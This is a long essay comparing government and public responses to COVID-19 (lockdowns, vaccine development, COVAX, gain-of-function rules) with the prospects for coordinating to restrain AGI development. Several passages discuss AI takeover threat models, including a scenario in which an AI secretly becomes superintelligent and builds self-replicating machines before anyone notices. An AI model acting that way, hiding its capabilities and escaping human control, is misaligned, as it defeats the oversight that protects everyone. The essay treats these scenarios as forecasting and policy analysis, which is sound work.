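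At the other extreme, the economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke concluded in a 2022 review of first-wave studies that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States had reduced COVID-19 deaths by 0.2%, a figure they later raised to 3.2%. Critics objected that the review excluded most epidemiological models and that a few studies determined its result. The economists also measured a much narrower effect than Imperial had, counting only what compulsory rules achieved beyond official advice. The two estimates can't both be right about lockdowns in the ordinary sense of the word, but much of the gap comes from whether lockdowns are credited with the distancing people did out of fear.

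A *Science* study of 41 countries, led by Jan Brauner, had intermediate results. It found that closing schools and universities and banning gatherings had large effects, but that a stay-at-home order reduced R by only about a further 13% in countries that had already taken these measures.

A small reduction in contacts can still save many lives, because its effect compounds with each generation of infections. If the 8.5% fall in outings in Japan reduced infections by the same proportion, then after ten generations there would be almost 60% fewer new cases than without the fall (1 − 0.915¹⁰). If R had been 1.05 beforehand, the request alone would have made a growing epidemic shrink. So although the mobility studies show that most of the change was a reaction by millions of frightened people, and that governments added to it, they don't show that the orders were useless.

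Even *The Case Against Lockdowns* (2021) concedes that there was arguably a good case for lockdown orders in March 2020, when it looked as though the virus might otherwise overwhelm hospitals within weeks. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry rejected the criticism that ministers were wrong to lock down on 23 March, but said they had put themselves in that position by failing to act earlier. Hallett, the inquiry's chair, thinks that if the milder restrictions of 16 March had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. A late reaction can therefore avoid the worst outcome but cause much more disruption than an earlier one would have.

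### Sleepwalk bias and self-interest

Schubert had described a similar mistake four years before the pandemic. He used the term "sleepwalk bias" for the tendency of people who predict disasters to assume that everyone else will sleepwalk into them. Marx, for example, predicted that the ruling classes would fail to prevent a revolution. Others predicted that the world would run out of resources or that computers would fail in the year 2000. Schubert thought that some of these disasters could have happened if people had not acted to prevent them.

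He suggested two causes: extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. "The hospitals will collapse" may be a fair description of what would happen if nobody acted, but a poor prediction of what will happen. Schubert later quoted the political theorist Jon Elster on our tendency to treat other people as "younger siblings" who are less able to think ahead than we are. This description fits the rationalists who planned to stay home but assumed that the general public would keep going to parties.

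Martin told Schubert that they had independently described the same effect. If they are right, people who worry about AI may be too gloomy for the same reason. Martin quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who makes a version of the argument in terms of money. A 1% chance of killing all 330 million Americans amounts to 3.3 million expected deaths. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million when assessing safety rules, so the United States should be willing to pay about $33 trillion to remove that risk, even if it counts only the lives of Americans alive today. It would spend almost nothing only if something had gone badly wrong.

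But Schubert's examples are all disasters that didn't happen, and readers of his post offered others that people saw coming and that did happen, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. One reader said that the only proper test would be to gather a representative sample of warnings and check how they turned out, which nobody in the discussion had done. Schubert also listed conditions in which sleepwalking is more likely. The disaster may come too fast, or people may be unsure whether it is coming. Voters may not find it vivid enough to put ahead of more immediate concerns. Rivalry may get in the way, or each party may hope to benefit from the others' sacrifices. The problem may also be technically harder than it first looks. A pessimist about AGI would say that all of these conditions apply.

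The most damaging reply to Martin came from a commenter under his essay, who feared that the effect had only worked because isolating yourself "happened to be a very selfishly effective intervention". Someone who stayed at home in March 2020 was much less likely to catch the virus that week, whatever the neighbours did, and the public good was a by-product. The commenter thought this also explained why governments did so little in January and February, when individuals did not yet feel threatened, and concluded that we can't expect the effect to help in the same way with risks that are structured differently.

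AI differs from a pandemic in this respect. As an epidemic gets worse, each person has more reason to stay at home, which slows the epidemic. As AI systems become more powerful, they become more dangerous, but they also become more profitable and more useful to armies. A developer who holds back then gives up more than before, and rivals can take most of the benefit. Self-interest may therefore lead developers to add to the danger as it grows.

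Self-interest doesn't explain everything people did in 2020. Healthy people in their twenties were in little danger from the virus, and most of them obeyed the rules anyway. Politicians closed businesses that wanted to stay open and accepted enormous economic losses. They did so partly to avoid being blamed for overflowing hospitals, and fear of blame could also motivate them to act on AI. If voters became as frightened of AI as they were of COVID-19, a government could impose restrictions on developers who didn't want to restrain themselves. This response would depend on politics, so it would be slower than a person deciding not to go to a restaurant.

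### A late reaction in a fast takeoff

Martin imagined how the effect might appear in a slow takeoff. Some warning sign gets slightly worse every day for a couple of years. Safety researchers raise the alarm, and most people ignore them. Small disasters happen, but nobody learns from them, and officials say there is nothing to worry about. Then attitudes change suddenly for no obvious reason, and governments ban and restrict AI development just before the crisis, or just after it is too late.

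Which of those endings we get would depend on facts that nobody chose. Martin points out that the same slow governments would have beaten a less contagious virus. European lockdowns reduced R from about 3 to about 0.7, a cut of 77%. The same cut would have brought an initial R of 2 below 0.5, but it would have left an initial R of 8 above 1.8, and cases would have kept growing under lockdown.

Speed matters in the same way, because a reaction can only form a control system if it arrives before the harm becomes irreversible. In 2020, governments took weeks to react even to a disaster they could watch on television. Cases in Britain were doubling about every three days in mid-March, so a three-week delay allowed seven doublings, a 128-fold increase. The country could just about survive that. If a danger doubled every day, the same delay would multiply it about two million times.

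In *Hinges and crises*, Kulveit and technicalities (2022) therefore limit the lessons of COVID-19 to certain AI scenarios. Jan Kulveit is an alignment researcher who worked on the pandemic response, and "technicalities" is his co-author's LessWrong username. They think the lessons apply if the crisis unfolds over weeks or years, governments have some role in it, people can see at least part of the risk, and the general population gets involved. They think the lessons are much less useful if an AI escapes from a computer and becomes vastly more intelligent within hours.

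A reader named Donald Hobson replied with a scenario of that second kind. A researcher has a clever idea, writes some code and runs it on rented computers. To everyone else it looks like any other AI project. The system becomes superintelligent and secretly designs self-replicating machines, and the public notices nothing until everyone is dying, when it is too late for panic to help. Kulveit knew the scenario but thought it less likely than Hobson did. He pointed out that the largest recent results had come from teams that spent millions of dollars on computing and understood they were doing something big. He also described slower routes, such as an AI built for hacking that causes a major disaster, after which the world reacts.

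Even in a slow crisis, a late reaction may fail. *The date of AI Takeover* argues that the point of no return could come years before AI systems hold any visible power. For example, one developer may have a dangerous system safely contained while its competitors are about to build their own, with too little time left to persuade them of the risk. This would be like a virus with an incubation period of several years, which would infect nearly everyone before people saw anyone fall ill.

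A later commenter under Martin's essay raised a practical difficulty with last-minute bans. Governments would probably restrict the computing power available to developers, but developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. If a ban arrived when AI was within a factor of 10 to 100 of the dangerous level, and better methods cut the computing needed threefold every year, the gap would close in about two to four years. A panic might provide that much time, but somebody would have to use it well, and the effect Martin describes involves no planning.

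Some people who run AI companies nevertheless count on something like it. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said that the risk of human extinction from AI was "pretty high" but that humanity would be more likely to rally as the risk grew. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call this reckless. They describe technical people who expect governments to solve the problem and politicians who expect technical people to solve it.

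Pichai's hope also assumes that people will be able to tell when the risk is growing. Martin says his effect likewise depends on leaders and the public knowing the current danger. In 2020 they had daily counts of cases and deaths, which no earlier generation had during a pandemic, but nobody publishes a similar measure of how close an AI system is to escaping human control. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* describes an earlier assumption that some warning shot would wake politicians up in time, and a later doubt that it would.

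### Excess deaths, preparedness and trust

Countries fared very differently in the pandemic. The WHO estimated that in 2020 and 2021 the United States had about 140 excess deaths a year per 100,000 people, and Britain about 109. New Zealand had minus 28, meaning fewer people died than in normal years, partly because closed borders and distancing also kept out flu. The WHO published no estimate for Taiwan, but fewer people died there in 2020 than in 2019.

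New Zealand locked down on 25 March 2020, when it had about 200 cases and no deaths, and by June it had no known cases left. Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. It relied on border controls, quarantine and contact tracing, and had no national lockdown in 2020. The virus eventually spread in both countries. When Taiwan let it spread in 2022, about 20,000 more people died than in the previous year. But most of the population had been vaccinated by then, and both governments had been holding the virus back to allow time for vaccination.

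Experts had not predicted this ranking. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked countries by how well prepared they were for an epidemic and put the United States first, Britain second and New Zealand 35th. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found that scores on such indices had no meaningful connection with how many people caught the virus or how many of those died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If the link is causal, raising trust between citizens everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections, and raising trust in government to that level would have prevented about 13%.

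The scores may be more useful than that suggests. Jorge Ledesma and colleagues found in 2023 that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, after adjusting for the age of their populations and for deaths that governments had failed to count. The United States remained a clear exception. A high score showed that a country had laboratories, plans and specialists, but nobody had measured whether its leaders would use them.

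Martin also pointed to trust, since people who agree on the facts can respond to them without waiting for orders. He thought it might explain why Japan and the Nordic countries had done better than their official measures would suggest. *People find it far easier to forgive others for being wrong*, a 2020 discussion on LessWrong, argued that people who praised Germany were setting the standard too low, because Japan had a much lower death rate even though it seemed to have made plenty of mistakes. Japan had confirmed fewer than 1,000 deaths among 126.5 million people. Even if the real number was 4,000, that was about 31 per million, less than a third of Germany's rate.

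Being an island helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Britain is an island too. Similar places didn't always behave alike either. In *The Weirdness of Government Variation in COVID-19 Responses*, Hanania observed that Los Angeles County and neighbouring Orange County had the same level of infection but very different rules about masks in shops. He was surprised that voters on one side of the line mostly didn't complain. On most issues, he argued, neighbouring governments are pulled towards similar policies, but with COVID-19 they seemed able to do whatever they liked.

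This fits Aaronson's view that a lot depends on who happens to hold the job, since two counties in the same state have largely the same institutions. But it is weaker evidence about whole countries. A post on the economics site Econlib compared Taiwan with Sweden. Both refused to close schools and restaurants, and Taiwan did far better on deaths and economic growth. Critics said Sweden was too different from Taiwan to have copied it. The post grants that Sweden perhaps had no chance of doing so in early 2020, but calls the objection unhelpful. That is fair if we want to know which policy was best, but whether Sweden could have acted like Taiwan matters a great deal for forecasting what the next government will do.

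### Kulveit's argument from variance

Kulveit used these differences to argue against Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2022. He agreed that the world's response to AI might be useless, but thought it also had a decent chance of being fairly productive. He described the first reactions to COVID-19 as ranging from "highly incompetent" in the United States to "quite competent" in Taiwan, and named Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland as other countries that did mostly sensible things early on. He guessed that a good early response was only one or two standard deviations better than the median one. He argued that failure isn't inevitable, since ordinary human governments like Taiwan's had responded well.

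Another commenter replied that the good responses might have causes that won't be present for AI, such as Taiwan's experience of SARS. Kulveit agreed that experience of SARS would be irrelevant, but he listed other factors that had mattered. He thought that access to an adviser who understands the problem well when politicians start to panic, and the technical resources available to governments, could both be better for AI than they were for COVID-19. The public's trust in institutions and the state's ability to carry out many decisions quickly could change in either direction. Kulveit, who said he had seen from the inside how governments decide things, believed that a good adviser to an American president could usually make the response "moderately sane" if the president listened.

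The commenter also thought AI was a harder problem, because masks and closed borders are cheap and effective against a pandemic and nothing comparable exists for AI. COVID-19 also didn't raise arguments about whether the virus had rights or whose values it should have. Kulveit disputed the commenter's claim that people find pandemics easy to understand. He said officials had often been badly confused about exponential growth. His colleagues had made an educational game about it, and a year into the pandemic some policymakers told them that the game had finally made them understand.

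A defender of Nate Soares, who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism, made a stronger version of the objection elsewhere. In Soares's view, restraining AGI is harder than anything governments have ever achieved. If so, the fact that Taiwan did much better than the United States is little reassurance, because even the best government in the sample would fail. Comparing pandemic responses cannot settle whether the problem is that hard.

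Czechia, one of the countries on Kulveit's list, made masks compulsory in March 2020 and had only a few hundred deaths in the first wave, but a year later it had one of the highest death rates in the world. Kulveit claimed only that these countries had responded well at first, and he said that almost everyone made mistakes later. In a pandemic, a good start helps even if it doesn't last, because the people it saves can get vaccinated the following year. But a country that restrained AI for six months and then lost patience would gain only about six months.

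The hardest problem for his argument is how many governments have to do well at the same time. If performance follows a bell curve and a competent response is one standard deviation above the median, about one government in six will manage it. Against the virus, about thirty of two hundred countries would respond competently, and their people would be much safer. But if one unrestrained developer can endanger everyone, those thirty are only as safe as the most careless country able to build AGI. If only the United States and China could build it, and each had an independent one-in-six chance of responding well, the chance that both would is about 3%. With a third country, it falls below 0.5%.

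The calculation is too pessimistic if governments don't decide independently, and Kulveit thinks they don't. He says the typical government reacts to a new crisis by copying another, which is how lockdowns spread across Europe within about two weeks of Italy's. If China reliably copied a competent United States, or the United States a competent China, the chance that both would respond well would be close to one in six again. But a country that copied Italy's lockdown was protecting its own hospitals, while one that copied another country's restraint on AI would be giving up an advantage.

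## Vaccine development, approval and distribution

Optimists and pessimists about AI both cite the COVID-19 vaccines. Optimists point out that governments helped produce several good vaccines within a year, far faster than anyone had before. Pessimists reply that scientists had designed a working vaccine by mid-January 2020, and that most people waited more than a year for it.

### From the genome to authorization

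Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled the design of its vaccine two days later. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that causes the body's cells to make one of the virus's proteins so that the immune system learns to recognise it. Moderna could therefore design it from the genetic sequence without growing the virus. The first volunteers received injections in March, and the large trials began in late July. In November, Moderna and the partnership of Pfizer and BioNTech each announced that its vaccine was about 95% effective. The United States authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December, 335 days after the genome was published.

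A new vaccine usually takes ten years or more. Before COVID-19, the record was about four years, for a mumps vaccine in the 1960s. Part of the delay is financial, because each stage of testing costs more than the last and companies wait for one result before paying for the next. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, found that companies mostly followed the usual steps in 2020 but overlapped them. Some tested animals at the same time as people or combined two phases of human trials. All of them still checked the vaccine's safety in a small group before starting a large trial.

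### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, run jointly by its health and defense departments. Officials backed six vaccines of three different types, so that a flaw in one type would not make the programme fail. If each vaccine had an independent one-in-three chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed was 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%. By the end of February 2021 the FDA had authorized three of the six.

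The main obstacle to speed was manufacturing. A company that builds a production line before trial results come in loses the investment if the vaccine fails, so it normally waits. A government can afford that loss much more easily, because a few months of a pandemic cost a country far more than a wasted factory. According to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021), the first contracts were worth $12.8 billion and covered 600 million doses, or about $21 a dose. Five of the companies accepted money for development and let officials into their factories. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the government promised to buy 100 million doses at $19.50 each if the FDA authorized them.

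Officials also gave vaccine makers priority for scarce supplies and sped up visas for foreign engineers. Production still fell well short of the goal of 300 million doses, with the first due by January 2021. Companies had released 63.7 million doses by the end of that month, and states often did not know how many they would get or when. By late March, though, Americans had received about 148 million injections.

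Yudkowsky's first cause of inadequacy is that nobody gains by solving the problem. Warp Speed dealt with this by making sure that a company with a working vaccine would have a buyer.

### Estimates of deaths averted

Estimates of how many lives the vaccines saved differ more than tenfold. The best-known figures come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022), which modelled the epidemic in 185 countries, excluding China. The paper estimated how fast the virus must have been spreading in each country to cause the deaths that occurred, then reran the model with the same pattern of contacts but no vaccines. Without vaccines, the model produced 14.4 million more deaths in the first year using official death counts, or 19.8 million more using excess deaths.

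Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2024), in *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, arrived at only 2.5 million lives over nearly four years, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million. (*JAMA Health Forum* published the final version in 2025.) They did not simulate an epidemic. For each age group they calculated

lives saved = *N* × *P* × *F* × *E*,

where *N* is the number of people vaccinated, *P* the share of them who would otherwise have caught the virus, *F* the share of infected people who would have died and *E* the share of those deaths that the vaccine prevents. For example, they assume that 46% of the 469 million people aged 70 or over and living outside care homes got a vaccine before they caught the virus. They also assume that the Omicron variant would have infected all of these people and killed 0.6% of them, and that vaccines prevented half of the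 deaths. That gives 469 million × 0.46 × 1 × 0.006 × 0.5, or about 647,000 lives.

For the period before Omicron, which roughly matches the year that Watson and colleagues studied, the method gives 1.1 million lives saved, about a thirteenth of their 14.4 million. Much of the gap comes from *P*, the share of vaccinated people who would otherwise have caught the virus. Ioannidis and colleagues assume it was only 20% in that period, whereas in the other model the Delta variant spreads widely through unvaccinated populations. Ioannidis and colleagues also assume lower death rates and weaker vaccine protection, and they leave out people who benefited because vaccinated neighbours were less likely to infect them.

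The higher estimate has a serious weakness, which Watson and colleagues acknowledge: it makes no allowance for people changing their behavior as deaths mounted. It implies that 31.4 million people would have died in one year without vaccines, about five times as many as the same model attributes to the whole pandemic up to that point. People would surely have stayed at home more in response, as they did in 2020. Some of the benefit counted as lives saved was therefore that vaccines let people go out again without dying in large numbers.

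The low estimate is probably too low for the first year. *Evaluation of Effectiveness of Global COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* found more than 1.5 million deaths averted in just 12 countries by mid-November 2021, and CIDRAP's *Global COVID vaccination saved 2.4 million lives in first 8 months* describes a study of 141 countries. A total of several million seems most likely. But the programme was a bargain even on the lowest of these estimates. Ioannidis and colleagues calculate that vaccines averted one death per 5,400 doses. At Pfizer's first American price, that is about $105,000 per life, excluding the cost of giving the injections. American agencies value a life at $10 million, about 100 times as much.

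### Challenge trials, slow review and delayed first doses

Rationalist critics mostly accept that the vaccines were a triumph but say they could have come months sooner. Their first complaint is about human challenge trials. In an ordinary trial, researchers vaccinate half the volunteers and wait for enough people to fall ill. Pfizer's had about 44,000 volunteers and took more than three months to produce a result. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect the volunteers, so a hundred people might provide an answer within weeks. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and two colleagues proposed this in March 2020, and tens of thousands of people later offered to take part.

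Britain ran the first COVID-19 trial that deliberately infected volunteers, but the government did not announce the funding until October 2020. Researchers at Imperial College London began the infections in March 2021, three months after Britain had started vaccinating the public. The trial did not test a vaccine. The researchers put a tiny dose of the virus into the noses of 36 healthy people aged 18 to 29. About half became infected, and none fell seriously ill.

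It is hard to say how much time an early challenge trial would have saved. The British team needed more than four months to prepare. At that pace, a team that started in April 2020 would have infected its first volunteers in August and needed several more weeks to find the right dose of virus. It might then have had a result for a vaccine in October, about a month before Pfizer did. A government that moved faster could have had one sooner. But very few vaccine doses would have been available, and a trial of young adults could not have shown whether the vaccine protected older people or had rare side effects.

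The critics also objected to the FDA's review. Pfizer applied on 20 November and waited three weeks, and British regulators reached the same decision nine days before the FDA. The harm can be roughly estimated by assuming that starting the whole vaccination programme a day earlier would have saved as many lives as the programme saved on an average day of its first year. That is about 3,000 lives worldwide on the low estimate and 39,000 on Watson's lower estimate, so delaying the whole programme by three weeks would have led to between 63,000 and 830,000 deaths. A faster review would have saved far fewer lives, because it would have released only the doses already in storage and would not have sped up production. The first American shipments contained 2.9 million doses.

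The third complaint, about "first doses first", is the strongest. Both vaccines required two doses, three or four weeks apart. While supplies are short, a health service can give *n* people one dose each or *n*/2 people two doses each. If one dose prevents a share *e*₁ of deaths and two doses prevent *e*₂, the first policy saves more lives whenever

*e*₁ > *e*₂ ÷ 2.

If two doses are 95% effective, giving one dose each to twice as many people protects more people overall as long as a single dose is more than 47.5% effective. British data soon showed that one dose prevented about 80% of hospital admissions among people over 80. Britain had already delayed the second dose to twelve weeks on 30 December 2020, but the United States kept to the schedule used in the trials.

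A simulation in the *BMJ*, led by Santiago Romero-Brufau, found that delaying the second dose would prevent 26 deaths per 100,000 people if the first dose was 80% effective, and none if it was only 70% effective. In the United States, that rate would mean about 86,000 deaths prevented, but the simulated epidemic killed roughly three times as many people as the real one did there in the first half of 2021, so 30,000 is a more reasonable guess. American officials had a real argument against delaying, since nobody had tested the longer gap between doses and protection from a single dose might have faded quickly. But both policies were uncertain, and officials treated the one in the trial protocol as the safe choice.

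The British government wasted February 2020, but it was later the first to authorize the Pfizer vaccine and the first to run a COVID-19 challenge trial, and it was quick to delay second doses so that more people could get a first. Anyone who judged it incompetent after the first wave would have predicted all three wrongly.

### Denmark and the AstraZeneca vaccine

Outside critics made mistakes too. On 11 March 2021 the Danish Health Authority (2021) suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for two weeks after reports of blood clots, saying it was too early to tell whether the vaccine had caused them. Other European governments also suspended it. A week later Mowshowitz called the suspensions "ludicrously stupid several times over". He argued that vaccinated people had suffered no more clots than expected by chance, and that even if the vaccine had caused every clot and every clot had been fatal,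 it would still be worth taking by several orders of magnitude. A LessWrong commenter later objected that official Danish calculations had supported the decision to stop using the vaccine.

Mowshowitz was wrong about the cause. On 7 April the European Medicines Agency (EMA) found a probable link between the vaccine and a rare syndrome of clots with a low platelet count. A week later the Danish health authority gave its own reasons for continuing the rollout without the vaccine in Sundhedsstyrelsen's *Vedr. fortsat udrulning af COVID-19 vaccine i Danmark uden Vaxzevria®* (2021). Data from Denmark and Norway suggested about one clot in the veins of the brain for every 40,000 people vaccinated, when researchers would have expected none in so short a period. Between 20% and 40% of these cases might be fatal, or about one death per 100,000 to 200,000 people vaccinated.

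Denmark had other vaccines on order, and dropping AstraZeneca's set its vaccination calendar back by only about three weeks (Wenande, 2021, *Denmark first country in the world to completely axe AstraZeneca vaccine*). The vaccine's risks therefore have to be compared with those of waiting a few weeks, rather than those of never getting vaccinated.

The death rates that Ioannidis and colleagues use and the EMA's estimates of clots by age allow a rough check. Assuming that waiting exposed a person to a 1% chance of infection favors the AstraZeneca vaccine, since about 0.3% of Danes tested positive each month that spring.

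| Age | Deaths per million from waiting | Deaths per million from clots |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.2 | 4–8 |
| 30–39 | 1 | 4–7 |
| 40–49 | 3.5 | 4–8 |
| 50–59 | 12 | 2–4 |
| 60–69 | 51 | 2–4 |

On these figures, Danes under 40 were several times safer waiting for another vaccine, while people in their sixties were much safer taking this one. Camilla Foged, a professor of vaccine design, reached a similar conclusion in DKNYT's *Eksperter bakker op om dansk AstraZeneca-stop*. She said that when infection rates are low, people aged 60 and over are the only group in which the vaccine prevents more deaths than it causes serious clots. The calculation leaves out onward infections, and including them would favour the vaccine. But Mowshowitz's claim was about personal safety, and it was wrong for younger Danes.

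The commenter was therefore right about the April decision, but that decision does not justify the March suspension. Sundhedsstyrelsen's *Vedr. brug af COVID-19 Vaccine Janssen® og Vaxzevria® i de danske vaccinationsprogrammer* (2021) describes the suspension as a precaution taken with incomplete knowledge, and the April decision as a weighing of benefits and harms that applied only to Denmark at that time. A country with more infections, fewer alternatives and many unvaccinated old people had much less reason to stop using the vaccine, so Mowshowitz's criticism is stronger there.

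He and others also worried that suspensions would frighten people away from vaccines in general. Danes stayed willing to get vaccinated, according to *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine*, which compared survey answers from shortly before and after the first reports of clots. They did lose confidence in the AstraZeneca vaccine. Ældre Sagen, an organisation for older people, warned the authority in *Bekymring for AstraZeneca-vaccine* (2021) that many of its members would refuse it.

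Like Yudkowsky on the Bank of Japan, Mowshowitz was far too confident about the size of a particular mistake. A list of government failures compiled from critics' complaints will include some things that weren't failures.

### COVAX and the sharing of doses

Governments had planned to share vaccines through COVAX, which the WHO and two international vaccine organisations set up in 2020 to buy doses for the whole world. Rich countries could order through it in case the vaccines they had chosen themselves failed, while donors would pay for doses for 92 poorer countries. COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of the people in those poorer countries by the end of 2021, and the WHO wanted every country to reach 40% by then.

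Watson and colleagues found that by 8 December 2021, 41 countries were short of the first target and 96 were short of the second. About 69% of people in high-income countries had received a full course, compared with less than 4% in low-income countries. COVAX had planned to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not deliver its billionth until mid-January 2022.

Rich governments had mostly bypassed COVAX by signing their own contracts with manufacturers. By April 2021, the United States alone had bought 1.2 billion doses, nearly four for every American. India, home to COVAX's largest supplier, stopped most exports that spring when its own cases surged. Some manufacturers did not deliver the doses they had promised COVAX, and some of the doses that did arrive were about to expire.

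Watson and colleagues estimate that meeting the 20% target would have saved another 157,000 lives and meeting the 40% target about 600,000, which would have added 3% to their estimate of 19.8 million lives saved. The study that CIDRAP describes found a larger effect. In that study, equitable distribution would have raised the lives saved from 2.4 million to 3.03 million. These gains are fairly modest because rich countries have older populations, so each dose given there tended to save more lives. In low-income countries, though, reaching 40% would have more than doubled the lives saved.

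Even competent, well-informed leaders had reason to keep doses at home. A prime minister who sent doses abroad while her own voters were still waiting would have risked her job, and she could not be sure that other governments would share theirs.

### Paying firms to build and holding them back

Operation Warp Speed succeeded at something governments find relatively easy. The companies wanted the money, voters wanted the vaccine, and the United States didn't need any other country's agreement. AI coordination, which means restraining companies jointly with rival governments, has none of these advantages. COVAX is a closer comparison, because it required governments to give something up for the benefit of foreigners, and most of them didn't.

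Warp Speed needed only one of its six vaccines to work, so an independent one-in-three chance for each gave a 91% chance overall. Preventing a dangerous AGI requires every developer capable of building one to hold back. If there were six such developers, each with an independent one-in-three chance of holding back, the chance that all six would do so is about 0.14%. A government can improve those odds by regulating several developers at once, but not by funding more of them.

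In September 2020, when President Trump was pressing for a vaccine before the November election, the heads of nine competing drug companies publicly promised not to seek authorization until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. They kept the promise, even though Russia had approved its own vaccine a month earlier without such a trial. This is an example of rivals agreeing not to rush out a dangerous product, but the promise was easy to keep because the FDA would have demanded the evidence anyway and a harmful vaccine would have damaged the companies' other business.

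The record also gives some support to Ngo's rule that governments will restrict new technology to avoid a small risk, even when the restriction causes large losses. Denmark stopped using a vaccine during the pandemic after two confirmed cases of the clotting syndrome there, and American regulators insisted on the tested dosing schedule while thousands of people a day were dying. But both cases fit the narrower rule equally well, since these agencies were using powers they already had. Even if regulators gained new powers over AGI, they would need evidence as concrete as the confirmed clotting cases to use those powers with the same confidence.

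Advance purchase could still be useful for AI safety. Governments could promise to buy tools that detect deception in AI systems, or chips that let inspectors verify how a rival is using them. This would reward companies for work that the market neglects. The same method would work just as well for building AGI. A government that saw AGI as urgent might launch its own Operation Warp Speed and pay several companies to build it as fast as possible, and the vaccine programme suggests that it would be good at this.

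## Gain-of-function research after the pandemic

Gain-of-function researchers strengthen a pathogen to study how it might evolve and prepare for it. Long before COVID-19, some scientists warned that an altered virus could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. Banning these experiments, like restraining AGI, would require governments to stop something, and hardly anyone makes money from the experiments. By late 2022 no major government had banned them, and pessimists about AI treated this as some of their best evidence.

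### Soares's argument

Nate Soares of MIRI made the fullest case in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). He recalled telling effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, in early 2021 to do everything possible to make governments sane about biological risks, as practice for AI. He argued that if the world could not agree to ban gain-of-function research after a pandemic that had killed tens of millions of people, it would not manage the much harder problem of AI.

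Governments fund much of the gain-of-function research, so they could end a lot of it by withdrawing the money. Soares described the forces behind this research as "half-a-dozen researchers thinking it's cool and might be helpful", whereas AI has enormous economic forces behind it, and the argument that it will end in catastrophe is murkier and more abstract. Yet he thought the people trying to improve pandemic policy had achieved "approximately nothing". Governments were still funding the dangerous work and neglecting things that would have helped, such as vaccine infrastructure.

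Soares considered two reasons for hope. The first was that AI may need only modest help from governments, a view he said he did not understand well enough to state fairly. The second was that governments may start to listen when sensible advisers are older and more senior. He had some sympathy for the second view, but he wanted its supporters to explain why these advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

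Two LessWrong comments had made similar arguments in April 2022. One responded to a proposal to stop AGI through regulation. It suggested that the proposal's supporters first get gain-of-function research banned, which would give them useful experience if they succeeded and at least end their dangerous optimism sooner if they failed.

The other comment was by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, in reply to Andrew Critch. Critch had criticised the idea that whoever first builds a safe AGI should use it to shut down everyone else's projects by force. He thought an AI company could instead demonstrate surprising abilities to influential outsiders, who would then help to regulate the technology. Wentworth replied that the world had not banned gain-of-function research, despite plenty of ideas for regulating it and plenty of frightening demonstrations of it. He asked why demonstrations of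 AI would lead governments to act together. He knew the analogy was imperfect but thought the differences strengthened his argument, since everyone knows what a plague looks like, while the worst problems with AI are hard to notice.

Jan Kulveit later called this a strange thing to ask for. Nobody in 1945 could have given an exact model of how governments would avoid a nuclear war, and some of the smartest people built explicit models that turned out to be wrong. That is a fair point about precision, but Wentworth might not have received even a rough model if he had asked for one.

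*Gain of Function Ban as Practice-Run/Learning for relevant AI Bans*, another comment in the discussion of Critch's post, took the idea of a practice run more literally. It argued that campaigning for a gain-of-function ban would teach people what works, or at least show them the obstacles. A failed attempt would also do less harm than a clumsy attempt to regulate AI, which might antagonise the industry or make one political party seem anti-AI and lead the other to support AI in response.

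### American policy from 2014 to 2026

The American dispute began in 2011, when two research teams that had made bird flu more transmissible wanted to publish their work. A federal advisory board at first opposed publishing the full details. It reversed itself in March 2012, as *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?* recounts, and the health department accepted the new advice. The Dutch government held up one of the papers until its author obtained an export licence.

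In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, soon let several of the affected projects continue, and it lifted the pause in December 2017. After that, a panel at the health department had to review any proposed research likely to create a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. But the funding agency decided which proposals to refer, and the panel saw only a handful.

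COVID-19 did not change this quickly. A 2021 Senate bill would have made the pause permanent and cut off federal money to any institution that did such research, but it stalled. In December 2022, two months after Soares's post, Congress barred the health department from funding work on enhanced pandemic pathogens in countries of concern, such as China. Florida banned the research in 2023.

In May 2024 the Biden administration published a stricter review policy that covered more pathogens. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes it as the product of a long and bitter dispute among experts and an attempt to balance the benefits of the research against its risks. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called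 for a replacement policy. According to *Trump executive order halts funding for high risk pathogen research* (2025), officials had 120 days to write it.

Officials took 441 days to produce the new policy, which the White House approved on 20 July 2026. In the meantime, they suspended 40 projects. About half of these concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Officials also stopped some research on antibodies.

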